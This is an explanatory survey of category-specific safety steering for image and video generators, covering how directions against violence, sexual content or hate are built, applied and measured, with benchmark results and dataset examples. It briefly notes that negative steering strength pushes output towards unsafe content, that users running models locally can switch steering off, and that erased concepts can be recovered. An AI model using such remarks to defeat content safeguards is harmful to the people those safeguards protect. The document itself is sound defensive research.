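# Category-specific safety directions: suppressing one kind of unsafe generated content at a time

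## What a safety direction is, and why categories are separated

A safety direction is a list of numbers that makes unsafe pictures less likely when an engineer adds it to the internal state of an image generator. Early versions used one direction for everything unsafe. Category-specific methods use a separate direction for each category, such as violence, sexual content or hate, so that an operator can, at least in principle, suppress one without affecting the others. Most of the research concerns text-to-image models, which produce an image from a written prompt, but researchers have also tried the same technique on video generators and language models.

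### From a prompt to a picture

The model's text encoder first turns the prompt into lists of numbers that guide the image. Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model still used for testing in many safety papers, uses the text encoder from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Newer generators often use a language model instead.

The picture starts as random noise. As Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) explain in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, the model estimates the noise, subtracts a small part of that estimate, and repeats. Removing all the noise at once would be extremely hard, so a typical run takes around 50 denoising steps. Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands into pixels.

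The prompt has its effect through guidance. At each step the model makes two noise estimates, one with the prompt and one without, and the difference between them shows which way the prompt pulls the image. The procedure then exaggerates that pull:

guided estimate = estimate without prompt + s × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

The number s, usually somewhere between 0 and 20, sets how strongly the text influences the image.

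### Moving an activation along a direction

The text encoder and the denoising network each have many layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. An activation often has more than a thousand entries, so one can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Prompts with similar meanings tend to land near each other in this space. If prompts describing bloodshed consistently land to one side of prompts describing the same scenes without blood, the arrow from the first group to the second is a direction. Adding it to an activation moves the activation towards the bloodless side.

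Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, write this out in its simplest form. They take safe-unsafe pairs, meaning two prompts that describe the same scene and differ only in the unsafe element. In one of their pairs a man lies still on a city sidewalk at night, and in its counterpart a bloodied corpse lies there. They record the activation for each prompt, subtract the unsafe one from the safe one, and average over all pairs:

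v = average of (h(safe) − h(unsafe))

During generation they add the result to the activation h of whatever prompt the user has typed:

new h = h + α × v

α is the steering strength. At zero, the model's behavior is unchanged, and larger positive values steer it more strongly away from unsafe content. Negative values steer it towards unsafe content, which is one reason researchers worry about misuse.

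A global direction comes from averaging over pairs from every unsafe category. The same formula gives a category direction when the average includes only that category's pairs, such as those for violence or hate. The formula does not guarantee that the resulting directions differ, so this has to be tested empirically.

### Filters, erasure and steering

Before safety directions, operators could already use filters, which inspect the prompt or the finished image and block content flagged as unsafe. Prompt filters take little compute but miss many prompts that lead to unsafe images. In *SteerDiff*, Zhang, He and Chen (2024) ran a plain blacklist on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that the share of unsafe images fell only from 30.2% to 17.9%. Much of the reason is that a prompt can produce an unsafe image without containing an offensive word. The test prompts came from a benchmark of real user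 prompts that Schramowski and colleagues had assembled, and an automatic toxicity scorer rated only 1.5% of them as toxic.

Filters on finished images avoid that problem. Stable Diffusion comes with one, but a host can switch it off, and Schramowski and colleagues found that a popular website was generating images the filter would have blocked. When an image filter works, it blocks the whole image, even if the only offending part is a splash of blood in an otherwise ordinary scene.

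Concept erasure changes the model's weights so that it can no longer draw the unwanted thing, or at least no longer does so readily. Some methods retrain the model, and others rewrite particular weights with a formula. Kil, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ASCG*, object that the change applies to every request, whatever the context. This is a serious drawback for treating categories separately, because an operator with several policies would need a separately edited model for each. Erasure also does not always remove the concept, and Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) point to studies in which attackers recovered supposedly erased concepts.

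Steering modifies the generation process without changing the model's weights, so the operator can choose a different setting for each request, and the user still gets a picture. However, the model keeps its ability to generate unsafe content. Chrabąszcz and colleagues acknowledge that unusual or adaptive prompts may get around their steering method, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can turn steering off by setting α to zero.

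### Why one direction came first, and why it is too coarse

A single direction is the obvious thing to try because it needs only one dataset and one number to tune, and no decision about which category a prompt belongs to. Safe Latent Diffusion, an early guidance method, took a similar approach, using a single text of twenty terms running from "hate" to "cruelty". The tests also encouraged this approach. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that the field has treated safety as a yes-or-no question in both its detectors and its methods.

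SteerDiff illustrates the strengths and limits of the pooled approach as of 2024. A small classifier scans the encoded prompt with a sliding window for phrases that belong to any of seven unsafe categories. When it finds one, a learned matrix shifts the phrase's encoding towards that of a safe counterpart, such as from "killed" to "saved". Poppi and colleagues add a fixed vector for the same purpose. With SteerDiff, the unsafe rate, or the share of generated images that a detector flags, fell from 30.2% to 4.5%. But the same matrix serves all seven categories, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SteerDiff cannot reduce violence while keeping nudity. They leave concept-specific steering to future work and add that SteerDiff's fixed strength may overcorrect borderline cases.

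That limitation matters because customers need different kinds of content blocked. A medical site needs images of naked bodies and open wounds but has no use for racist caricature. A news archive may need war photographs and even racist posters, but not pornography. A children's app needs all of these blocked. Schramowski and colleagues recognized part of this problem in 2022, when they noted that a professional artist and a four-year-old need different things, and they offered four settings of increasing strength. But adjusting the strength does not help the medical site, because a setting weak enough to allow anatomy also allows racist caricature.

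*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the "unsafe" label depends on the policy. Human annotators labelled the same 62 pairs of images under five written policies, and the share they had to call unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive to 59% under the strictest. Those two policies are deliberately odd (the strictest forbids a kiss), so the range overstates how much real operators would disagree. One of the policies in between allows sexually suggestive images but prohibits content that promotes self-harm, and no single direction can implement that kind of rule. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) fits the limits to individual users, with training data built from 1,000 user profiles.

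Kil and colleagues also make a technical argument against broad categories. Blood and weapons both count as violence but look nothing alike, and they argue that averaging such different things gives an imprecise signal, so weak steering fails to remove the content and strong steering damages harmless parts of the picture. If they are right, the same argument applies within narrower categories too, though how finely to divide seems to depend on the purpose. For steering, they split sexual content into nudity, explicit acts and suggestive poses, each with its own safe alternative, but they keep the broad category for deciding whether to intervene at all, since they expect a broad signal to catch more.

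### The category lists in use

Two lists of categories recur in this literature. The older one comes from I2P (inappropriate image prompts), a benchmark that Schramowski and colleagues released with Safe Latent Diffusion. It has 4,703 prompts in seven categories. The researchers searched Lexica, a public collection of Stable Diffusion prompts, with 26 keywords and phrases, and kept the prompts behind the top images. Real users wrote these prompts, which makes the benchmark realistic but untidy, and one prompt can have several category labels.

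The newer list comes from SafeSteerDataset, which Chrabąszcz and colleagues built for steering. It has six categories divided into 23 subcategories, with 100 safe-unsafe pairs in each, all written by a language model. The two lists cover similar content but divide it into different categories. The table pairs each I2P category with its nearest match.

| I2P category | Nearest place in SafeSteerDataset |
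|---|---|
| Hate | Hate: racism, hate symbols, stereotyping |
| Harassment | Split between Humiliation (bullying, public shaming, embarrassment) and Sexual (harassment) |
| Violence | Violence: physical harm, abuse, bloody content, torture |
| Self-harm | A subcategory of Violence |
| Sexual content | Sexual: nudity, pornography, sexual acts, sexual violence |
| Shocking images | Disturbing: horror, gross content |
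| Illegal activity | Illegal activity: theft and robbery, drug-related crime, explosion, environmental crime, counterfeiting |

A "violence direction" from SafeSteerDataset therefore includes self-harm, while one built on the I2P categories would not. Other lists differ too. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), for example, has six categories and 14 subcategories, and takes its categories from the usage policies of image platforms and large technology companies.

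The boundaries between categories within a single list are also unclear. SafeSteerDataset classes bullies slashing a student's bicycle tyres as humiliation, but bullies throwing a student's backpack into a puddle as violence. It also classes bullies passing round a nude photo of a crying student as violence, although an operator suppressing only sexual content would surely want to suppress that image too. Examples like these mix some humiliation and nudity into the violence average before any steering begins. This is one cause of leakage, which is any effect of one category's direction on another category's content.

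Hate raises a different difficulty because much of it depends on context. One of the unsafe prompts in SafeSteerDataset, categorized as racism, asks for a historical black-and-white photo of two water fountains, one labelled "Whites" and the other "Colored". In a history textbook, the same photo documents racism, and a direction that learns to remove it would make the model less useful to a museum. Another pair contrasts a profile picture of a wolf with one of the Wolfsangel, a symbol used by neo-Nazis. Neither the fountain photo nor the Wolfsangel picture contains anything comparable to blood or bare skin, and recognizing them as hateful requires knowledge from outside the picture.

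### Counting unsafe images

The unsafe rate has two common forms. The per-image rate is the share of all generated images that a detector flags, which papers also call the harmful rate or attack success rate. The worst-batch rate is the expected share of unsafe images in the worst batch when a batch is generated from each of 25 prompts. For unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P, Schramowski and colleagues reported 39% per image and 96% for the worst batch. Their method at its strongest setting reduced these to 9% and 60%. Few images overall were still unsafe, but a few prompts seemed to produce unsafe images most of the time. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023) found prompts like these across several models.

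Either number is only as good as the detector behind it, and detectors differ in what they can recognise at all.

NudeNet detects only exposed body parts, so it can't identify violence or hate. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) measured its accuracy at roughly 75% to 78% on three sets of images. On a subset chosen for its clear nudity cues, missed body parts far outnumbered false alarms. Kil and colleagues, in the *ASCG* study, complain that it also flags swimwear and sports clothing. Some of the variation between papers comes from their settings. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) uses a confidence threshold of 0.7, *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses 0.6, and *SHIFT* (2026) includes exposed feet, armpits and bellies in its count.

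Q16 detects a much wider range of content, but it only judges whether an image is inappropriate, without naming a category. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, adapted CLIP using 2,941 images that about 2,700 people had rated for how morally good or bad they seemed. The detector's verdicts therefore reflect the norms of those raters. Its designers deliberately made it cautious. In the Safe Latent Diffusion tests, its false alarm rate was about the same as the lowest unsafe rates reported, around 9%, so small differences near that level probably mean little.

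Most papers combine the two and call an image unsafe if either flags it. This is reasonable for a global direction but too coarse for category directions. A lower unsafe rate on I2P's hate prompts means that fewer images looked inappropriate in some way, but it doesn't establish that the hateful content was removed. The combined rule also can't be used to measure whether a violence direction has changed how much hate appears in a picture that is still violent.

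Papers that use the same rule can still report different baseline rates for the same model. On the sexual prompts of I2P, Schramowski and colleagues put Stable Diffusion 1.4 at 35% unsafe, and Zhang and colleagues put it at 46%. The first group counted only exposed genitals, while the second also counted breasts and buttocks, which partly explains the gap. On the hate prompts, the first group reported the higher rate, 40% against 27%, and the choice of body parts can hardly explain that. Comparing rates within one paper is therefore more reliable than comparing them across papers.

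ShieldGemma 2, a moderation model from Google, takes an image and a written policy and returns the probability of a violation, so it can separate categories to some extent. According to *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), its developers trained it on three policies: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, and violence or gore. It accepts other policies but was not tuned for them, and it does not cover harm that arises from words inside a picture. Both limitations affect hate, and the fountain signs are an example. In detector scores that Piao and colleagues collected on *UnsafeBench* (2024), a benchmark of real and AI-generated images, ShieldGemma 2 scored 72.9 out of 100 on sexual content, 57.5 on violence, 24.1 on hate and 15 on self-harm. Their own detector did best on hate, at 50.6. Different definitions may explain some of ShieldGemma 2's low scores, since its developers relabelled parts of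 the same benchmark and found far fewer violations. Chrabąszcz and colleagues use ShieldGemma 2 to judge all six of their categories, and a low unsafe rate for hate still deserves less trust than a low rate for nudity.

Vision-language judges are general models that can answer questions about an image, including which category it belongs to and whether it is badly distorted. In the *ASCG* study, Kil and colleagues used one to sort images into four groups: safe, partial nudity, full nudity, and not relevant, meaning that the image no longer shows what the prompt asked for. On a set of adversarial nudity prompts, the judge found that 46% of the images from an erasure method named RECE were no longer relevant. RECE had looked excellent by NudeNet, which flagged only 11% of its images, because a ruined image contains no body parts to detect.

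Kil and colleagues' own method shows how much the choice matters. On another set of prompts, NudeNet flagged 70% of the method's images, slightly more than the 64% for the unmodified model, while full nudity as rated by the judge fell from 43% to 10%. Many images had moved from full to partial nudity, which Kil and colleagues count as a success but which would not be one for a children's app.

When used as a judge, GPT-4o declines to score some unsafe images, and *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) counts every refusal as unsafe. It also warns against using NudeNet both to guide a method and to grade it, because the method may learn to satisfy the detector. For violence, at least, different graders seem to agree about which settings work better. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.943 between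 GPT-4o's scores and Q16's across models and settings, though this is only weak evidence that they agree on individual images.

### Measuring what happens to the rest of the picture

A method can lower the unsafe rate by ruining the images, so papers also report two measures of quality. The CLIP score uses CLIP to compare an image with its prompt, and higher is better. FID measures how far a set of images is from a reference set, and lower is better. In one test by Chrabąszcz and colleagues, a linear steering method cut the unsafe rate of the image generator Infinity from 31.7% to zero, but the CLIP score on harmless prompts fell from 0.33 to 0.07, which in practice means the images were noise. The damage was milder when Poppi and colleagues, as a control, pushed the generator Qwen-Image along a random direction, chosen without any knowledge of safety. The unsafe rate fell from 38.4% to 22.2%,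 while the CLIP score fell from 0.332 to 0.279 and FID rose from 31.5 to 42.1.

FID and CLIP scores are hard to compare across papers. Some papers compute FID against safe reference images and others against the unmodified model's output, and papers report CLIP scores on different scales. FID can also differ from human judgments of quality. Safe Latent Diffusion worsened FID from 14.4 to 18.8 at its strongest setting, yet about 64% of users in a comparison rated the steered images as equal or better in quality. Researchers usually compute both measures on everyday captions rather than on prompts for medical drawings or war photographs, where over-blocking (removing or refusing content that the rules allow) is most likely.

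## Finding a direction for each category

Researchers have found category directions in four ways: averaging over pairs of prompts, using a keyword, training a vector, and translating a direction from one model to another. These methods need very different amounts of data, and each can pick up things unrelated to the category.

### Averaging over pairs of prompts

The simplest method applies the averaging formula from the previous section to one category's pairs. A model splits each prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer produces a list of numbers for each token. Two prompts rarely have the same number of tokens, so Poppi and colleagues average over the tokens to get one list per prompt, then subtract the unsafe prompt's list from the safe prompt's. *SafeSteer* (2025), a method for language models (not to be confused with SafeSteerDataset), uses the same calculation.

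Activations with only two entries are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that three violence pairs give these invented values:

| Pair | Safe | Unsafe | Safe − unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, −1) |
| 2 | (6, 2) | (2, 1) | (4, 1) |
| 3 | (2, 3) | (0, 3) | (2, 0) |

The average of the last column is (3, 0). The first entry is higher for the safe prompt in every pair, so that difference remains in the average. The second entry is lower for the safe prompt in one pair and higher in another, so those differences cancel. Adding this direction, (3, 0), at a steering strength of 1 moves the unsafe prompt of pair 2 from (2, 1) to (5, 1), close to its safe counterpart at (6, 2).

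Now suppose the unsafe scenes all take place at night and the safe ones by day, and darkness lowers the second entry by 2. The unsafe activations become (1, 0), (2, −1) and (0, 1), and the average difference becomes (3, 2). Steering along this direction would still suppress violence but would also brighten every picture.

Averaging the differences gives the same result as averaging each group separately and subtracting, so it doesn't matter which safe prompt is paired with which unsafe one. Writing prompts in pairs is still useful because it gives both groups the same scenes in the same proportions. With enough pairs, accidental differences mostly cancel, but a difference that recurs across pairs, like the night scenes, remains in the average.

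Engineers can record the activations at any layer. Poppi and colleagues use the output of the text encoder. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* also takes pair differences at several depths of the denoising network, on the view that harmful content can be hard to detect in the encoded text and become clearer as the image forms.

### Writing the pairs

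Chrabąszcz and colleagues built SafeSteerDataset because existing benchmarks had plenty of unsafe prompts but no closely matched safe ones. They gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro one subcategory at a time and asked for ten scenarios with ten pairs each, for a total of 2,300 pairs. The instructions required both prompts in a pair to describe a similar scene, with the unsafe one adding the specific violation. In the good example they supplied, the safe prompt shows two boxers touching gloves before a fight, and the unsafe one shows a punch landing and drawing blood. The bad example paired a jogger in a park with a violent street fight, which differ in place, mood and number of people as well as in violence.

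Chrabąszcz and colleagues then checked each pair with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. They kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction. The filter seems to have removed little or nothing, since they report 2,300 pairs both as generated and in the final dataset, and one of their published examples scores 0.684, below the cutoff.

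Even a strictly applied threshold would measure only how much two prompts differ, not whether they differ in the right way. In one excellent pair, which scores 0.949, a person clings to a doorframe, in the safe prompt to avoid being pulled into a surprise party and in the unsafe one to resist a sexual assault. A much looser pair, which still passes at 0.711, matches a person chewing sugar-free gum with a close-up of food rotting inside a decayed tooth. The unsafe prompt adds something disgusting, but it also moves the camera inside a mouth. In many of the published examples, the unsafe prompt is also longer and more dramatic, and such recurring differences would end up in the average.

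A pair from the racism subcategory raises a more serious concern. The safe prompt describes a painting of people harvesting rice in a paddy field, and the unsafe prompt, which scores 0.820 with it, describes enslaved West Africans harvesting rice on a South Carolina plantation. If many of the hate pairs mention a minority only in the unsafe prompt, the hate direction will partly steer away from pictures of that minority. The usual measures would not detect this, because a picture without Black people can still be safe, sharp and a reasonable match for its prompt.

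Category size also affects a global direction computed from the whole dataset. Sexual content, violence and illegal activity have 500 pairs each, hate and humiliation have 300, and disturbing content has 200, so a plain average over all pairs gives violence two and a half times the weight of disturbing content. Averaging each category separately avoids this problem.

The two captions in a pair can be much more alike when the unwanted content is a name. To suppress pictures of public figures, Poppi and colleagues took ordinary photo captions and changed only a phrase such as "a person" to "Taylor Swift". They made 50 pairs for each of eight public figures and twelve brands. The evidence that the resulting directions work consists of example pictures, so their reliability is hard to judge. No similarly small edit exists for most violence or humiliation, where the harm lies in what people are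 doing to each other.

### Limits of a plain average

Good pairs don't guarantee a useful direction, because an average can describe only one shift. Chrabąszcz and colleagues show this with artificial two-dimensional data. When the unsafe points form a cloud to one side of the safe points, adding the average difference moves them onto the safe ones almost perfectly. When the two clouds have different shapes but the same center, the average difference is close to zero and steering does nothing. To imitate rules that depend on context, they also tried four clusters, two of which had to move inward and two outward, and the average was a compromise that suited none of them.

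Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested whether restricting the pairs to one category, sexual content, removes this problem. They concluded that even a single category is too complex for linear methods, which include the plain average, but their results support this less clearly than the paper suggests. On the image generator Z-Image, steering with the average difference reduced the unsafe rate from 41.5% to 7.3%, with the help of a gate that limited steering to activations resembling unsafe ones. The CLIP score on harmless prompts fell only from 0.35 to 0.34. Their own method, which trains a small neural network to compute a different shift for each activation, reached 4.7% with a CLIP score of 0.33. Most of the percentages in this test are multiples of 1/41, which suggests about 41 test images, so the two methods may differ by a single image.

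On a second generator, Infinity, the average difference did worse on safety, leaving 19.5% of images unsafe. The neural network left 9.8% unsafe but lowered the CLIP score from 0.32 to 0.22, while the average difference didn't change it. For sexual content, the average difference seems a reasonable starting point, at least when the pairs are good.

Averaging over tokens is another weakness. A single word can make a long prompt unsafe, and its contribution shrinks when it is averaged with twenty harmless ones. Chrabąszcz and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over an image's tokens may similarly miss unsafe content that occupies only a small area. In one of their examples, a prompt asks for a spiderweb tattoo with a swastika in its center, and steering with the average difference leaves the swastika intact.

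### Using a keyword

An operator who has no pairs can use the generator's own response to a word. At each denoising step the model can make an extra noise estimate for a keyword such as "violence", and the category direction is then

d(t) = estimate with "violence" − estimate without prompt

where t is the denoising step. This is the same subtraction that ordinary guidance uses, with a keyword in place of the user's prompt. The result points towards violence, so a safety method has to move the image the opposite way. Safe Latent Diffusion works on this principle, but it puts all its categories into one text. Using a separate keyword for each category turns the same method into a category-specific one.

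The model computes a keyword direction from the unfinished image, so the direction isn't a fixed vector like an average over pairs. The word "violence" gives one direction for a half-formed street fight and another for a half-formed picnic. The direction also changes as denoising proceeds. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Collides*, plotted the directions for several categories and found that the angles between them shifted from step to step. The method can therefore adapt to each picture, but the operator can't inspect or store the direction in advance.

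Keywords can work very well when they match the content. Xiang and colleagues ran Safe Latent Diffusion, which needs no examples or training, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with one category's keyword at a time. The sexual keyword reduced the unsafe rate on sexual prompts from 67.2% to 3.2%, and the violence keyword reduced it on violent prompts from 52.8% to 6.2%. However, each keyword adds a noise estimate to the usual two at every generation step, so one keyword increases computation by about half. Computing directions for seven categories separately would add seven estimates per step.

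A direction taken from a category's name depends on what the generator associates with that word. Poppi and colleagues tested a related shortcut. They joined the names of SafeSteerDataset's six categories into one text, ran it through the generator's text encoder, and used the result as a fixed safety vector. On the I2P benchmark, this reduced the unsafe rate of Flux1-Schnell from 30.7% to 14.9%. The rate fell only slightly for Z-Image-Turbo (30.4% to 28.3%) and rose slightly for Qwen-Image (38.4% to 40.7%). Directions from prompt pairs lowered the rate much more for all three generators.

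This test shows that a category's name can be a poor substitute for examples. It pooled the categories and worked on encoded text rather than noise estimates, so the keyword method might still work on the same generators. The results also depended on the prompts. On the adversarial prompt set MMA-Diffusion, the same vector reduced Qwen-Image's unsafe rate from 30.3% to 18.2% but still had no effect on Z-Image-Turbo.

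### Training a vector

Subtracting one prompt's encoding from another's is a middle course between using a keyword and using hundreds of pairs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions*, subtracted the encoding of "a person" from that of "a person wearing clothes". The resulting direction affected nudity but also changed many other things about the picture, because a single pair gives no way to average out the accidental differences between its prompts. Training can produce a cleaner direction without a large set of pairs.

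Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, trained vectors for the middle layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4's denoising network, where the network represents the picture most compactly. To learn an "anti-sexual" vector, they first generated images from the prompt "a gorgeous person" while using ordinary guidance to push away from the word "sexual". They then added noise to these images and had the model estimate that noise. This time the prompt was only "a gorgeous person", with nothing to indicate that the picture should be non-sexual. The model's weights stayed fixed, and training could change only a vector c that they added to the middle layer:

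c = the vector that minimizes the average of ‖true noise − estimated noise(noisy image, prompt, step, c)‖²

The prompt no longer specifies that the images are non-sexual, so the error can fall only if the vector c supplies that information. Each vector was trained for 10,000 steps on 1,000 generated images. The same vector is then used for every prompt and at every denoising step.

Li, Shen and colleagues learned the safe concept directly because reversing the unsafe one worked less well. On I2P's sexual prompts, the unmodified model had an unsafe rate of 37.5%. Learning a "sexual" vector and subtracting it reduced the rate to 29.8%, while learning an "anti-sexual" vector and adding it reduced the rate to 21.7%. They suggest that a reversed vector pushes activations into regions that training never covered. The opposite of "sexual" is also hard to put into words, since it could mean dressed,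 covered or a picture of something else.

They tried to learn one vector for "safety" as a whole but found it difficult to optimize, so they learned a vector for each of I2P's seven categories and added these together. Adding more vectors removed more unsafe content but made the images worse. They attribute this to the growing size of the combined vector, which pulls the image away from its prompt. Abstract categories such as hate, which can look like many different things, reduced image quality the most relative to the safety they added. The final version therefore used only the anti-sexual and anti-violence vectors.

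Those two vectors reduced the unsafe rate in all seven categories. The overall rate fell from 41% to 27%, sexual content from 38% to 22%, and violence from 44% to 30%. Harassment, for which the final version had no vector, fell from 34% to 18%, a larger proportional drop than for sexual content or violence. This broad effect suits an operator who wants to block everything, but not one who wants to choose which categories to block. The detectors in this test don't distinguish harassment from other unsafe content, so part of the drop may come from violence or nudity in the harassment prompts, and part may be leakage.

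Li, Chen and colleagues train their vector in a different place, the encoded prompt, and need no images of safe content. They start with an unsafe prompt, such as "an image of nudity", and a target concept, such as "nude". At each denoising step they calculate a noise estimate that points away from the concept:

target = estimate without prompt − w × (estimate with "nude" − estimate without prompt)

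where w sets how strongly to push. They then adjust a vector d so that the model, given the encoded prompt plus d, produces an estimate close to this target. The expression in brackets is a keyword direction, so training in effect compresses a direction that changes at every step into one fixed vector. The keyword's extra noise estimates are then needed only during training.

An encoded prompt in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 77 positions with 768 numbers each, or 59,136 in all. Training a vector of that size often gave distorted images. Li, Chen and colleagues avoided this by learning a single direction of 768 numbers and a weight for each of the 77 positions, 845 numbers in all. Compared with the full-size vector, this reduced the unsafe rate on I2P from 14% to 12% and improved both FID and the CLIP score. Training took about 15 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, with 60 short prompts.

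The safety vector from Li, Chen and colleagues is a global direction because it covers twenty concepts at once, the same list that Safe Latent Diffusion uses. It reduced the unsafe rate on I2P from 40% to 12%, compared with 29% for the 2023 method in the same test. This result weakens the idea that a single safety vector is inherently hard to learn. The earlier difficulty may have come from having to generate pictures of "safety" in general, which Li, Chen and colleagues avoid.

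The procedure allows an operator to train one vector for nudity and another for violence. Li, Chen and colleagues trained separate vectors for attributes such as "male" and "black" to balance who appears in pictures of different professions, and showed that several vectors can act on one image. Their examples suggest that each vector, including the safety vector, has less effect as more are added. They report no measurements of this, so it is unclear how many category vectors an operator could combine.

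### Translating a direction from another model

Each of these directions is specific to the model that produced it. For example, Li, Chen and colleagues had to train a new vector for SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, because its encoded prompts have a different size. Poppi and colleagues asked whether a direction could instead be computed once in a language model and translated for many generators.

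They start with 1,000 pairs from SafeSteerDataset and calculate the direction in a language model such as Llama 3.1. This direction has no meaning in a generator's text encoder, where vectors may have a different number of entries and each entry stands for something else. To connect the two models, they run 27,000 harmless texts from Wikipedia articles and photo captions through both. Each text gives one point in each model's space, and they subtract the average point in each space so that only positions relative to the center matter. They then fit a map that takes each point in the language model's space as close as possible to the same text's point in the encoder's space.

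They compare three kinds of map:

- An orthogonal map can only rotate or reflect the space, so it preserves lengths and angles as far as the two models' dimensions allow. A standard matrix calculation, singular value decomposition, finds the best one.
- A ridge map can be any matrix, so it can also stretch some directions and shrink others. A penalty on large entries keeps it from fitting quirks of the 27,000 texts.
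- A small neural network with one hidden layer can also bend the space.

Applying the map to the safety vector gives a direction in the generator's space, but its length is unreliable, because a map fitted to harmless text may stretch or shrink it arbitrarily. Poppi and colleagues therefore set the length separately:

v(target) = β × ‖v(source)‖ × T(v(source)) / ‖T(v(source))‖

T is the map, and the vertical bars stand for length. β is the typical length of the centered harmless activations in the generator's encoder divided by their typical length in the language model. Suppose the language model's direction is (3, 0), the map turns it to point along the second axis, and β is 2. The translated direction is then (0, 6), whatever length the map gave it. Without this length correction, steering still reduced unsafe content, but less strongly and less consistently.

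The table gives results on I2P for two generators, with Llama 3.1 as the source. The "native" direction comes from running the unsafe and safe pairs through the generator's own text encoder.

| Direction | Flux1-Schnell: unsafe rate | Flux1-Schnell: FID | Z-Image-Turbo: unsafe rate | Z-Image-Turbo: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 29.2 | 30.4% | 31.7 |
| Native | 8.5% | 35.3 | 9.1% | 42.1 |
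| Orthogonal map | 3.8% | 34.4 | 0.2% | 73.5 |
| Ridge map | 11.0% | 35.5 | 10.5% | 42.2 |
| Small neural network | 11.4% | 34.4 | 12.1% | 42.7 |

The ridge map and the neural network come close to the native direction on both measures and both generators. This is strong evidence that the translation works, and the neural network's extra flexibility seems to add nothing. The orthogonal map gives lower unsafe rates, which must come from its vector's direction because all three translated vectors have the same length. On Flux1-Schnell, it appears to beat the native direction without reducing image quality, but on the adversarial MMA-Diffusion prompts it left 7.6% of images unsafe, compared with 4.0% for the native direction. On Z-Image-Turbo, it almost eliminates unsafe images, but FID more than doubles, and much of the apparent safety probably comes from damaged images.

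Translation also worked for the video generator Wan2.2. Poppi and colleagues report that the unsafe rate fell from about 75% to about 7%, but the higher figure comes from a steering strength of −3, which pushes videos towards unsafe content. The drop from the unmodified generator's rate must therefore be smaller.

These figures are for a global direction. For category directions, Poppi and colleagues average each category's pairs separately in the language model and send each result through the same map, with the same β. The unsafe rate still falls as the steering strength rises, but they measure unsafe content overall, so their results don't establish that a translated violence direction acts mainly on violence. The map may also be less accurate for sexual content, because it can learn only from what varies in the harmless texts. Wikipedia describes many wars and crimes, but explicit sex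 is much rarer there and in photo captions.

Translation also has a limited practical advantage. A native direction needs only the same 1,000 pairs of text, and running them through a text encoder takes little compute, while translation needs 27,000 harmless texts for each new generator. Translation is most useful when the people who run the generator can't or don't want to handle unsafe prompts, since someone else can compute the direction and share only the vector.

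### Comparing the methods for a new category

| Method | What one new category needs | Where it tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Paired prompts | From 50 pairs for a name to 500 for a broad category | Picks up anything else that regularly separates the two groups |
| Keyword | One word or phrase | Depends on what the generator associates with the word; slows generation |
| Vector trained in the denoising network | About 1,000 generated images and 10,000 training steps | Abstract categories damage image quality |
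| Vector trained on encoded prompts | A few short prompts and some minutes of training | Safety tests cover only a pooled vector |
| Translation | Pairs for the language model, plus 27,000 harmless texts for each generator | The map may distort the direction, perhaps more for some categories than others |

Keywords are the easiest way to start, but pairs give an operator more control over what counts as safe. One pair in SafeSteerDataset contrasts a nude woman walking towards the surf with a woman in a bikini bottom. An average over pairs like this moves nude figures towards swimwear, which might suit a travel site. The operator of a children's app could write new pairs with fully dressed people on the safe side. The keyword "sexual" can't specify that difference, because it names only what to avoid. The vectors of Li, Shen and colleagues have a similar limitation, since the generator determines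 what a "non-sexual" picture looks like when it produces the training images.

Hate is difficult for most of these methods. The pairs may not separate hostility towards a group from the presence of that group. The 2023 trained vectors could not suppress hate without a noticeable loss of quality, because the category covered too many different images. Li, Chen and colleagues did not need such images, and their pooled vector reduced the unsafe rate on I2P's hate prompts from 45% to 17%. ESD, which retrains part of the model, reached 13%, and hate was the only one of the seven categories in which another method did better than theirs.

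## Applying a direction while an image is generated

A direction affects an image only through the rule that applies it to the model's activations, and the same direction can produce good images under one rule and noise under another. The rules differ most clearly in how they treat safe inputs.

### Adding, projecting and clipping

Addition is the simplest rule: new h = h + α × v. It moves every activation by the same amount, so even harmless prompts get a shift they don't need. How much this harms the images depends on the generator. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues added the average difference to Z-Image's activations for every prompt, the unsafe rate fell from 33.9% to 10.9%, while the CLIP score on everyday captions fell only from 0.35 to 0.34. The CLIP score fell further for Z-Image-Turbo, a faster related model, in tests by Poppi and colleagues, where the native direction lowered it from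 0.319 to 0.288.

A fixed shift is also the wrong size for many unsafe prompts. Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, point out that "an angry man" and "a furious man" contain different amounts of anger, as do different parts of one picture. Their method measures how much of the unwanted concept is present and subtracts a proportional amount.

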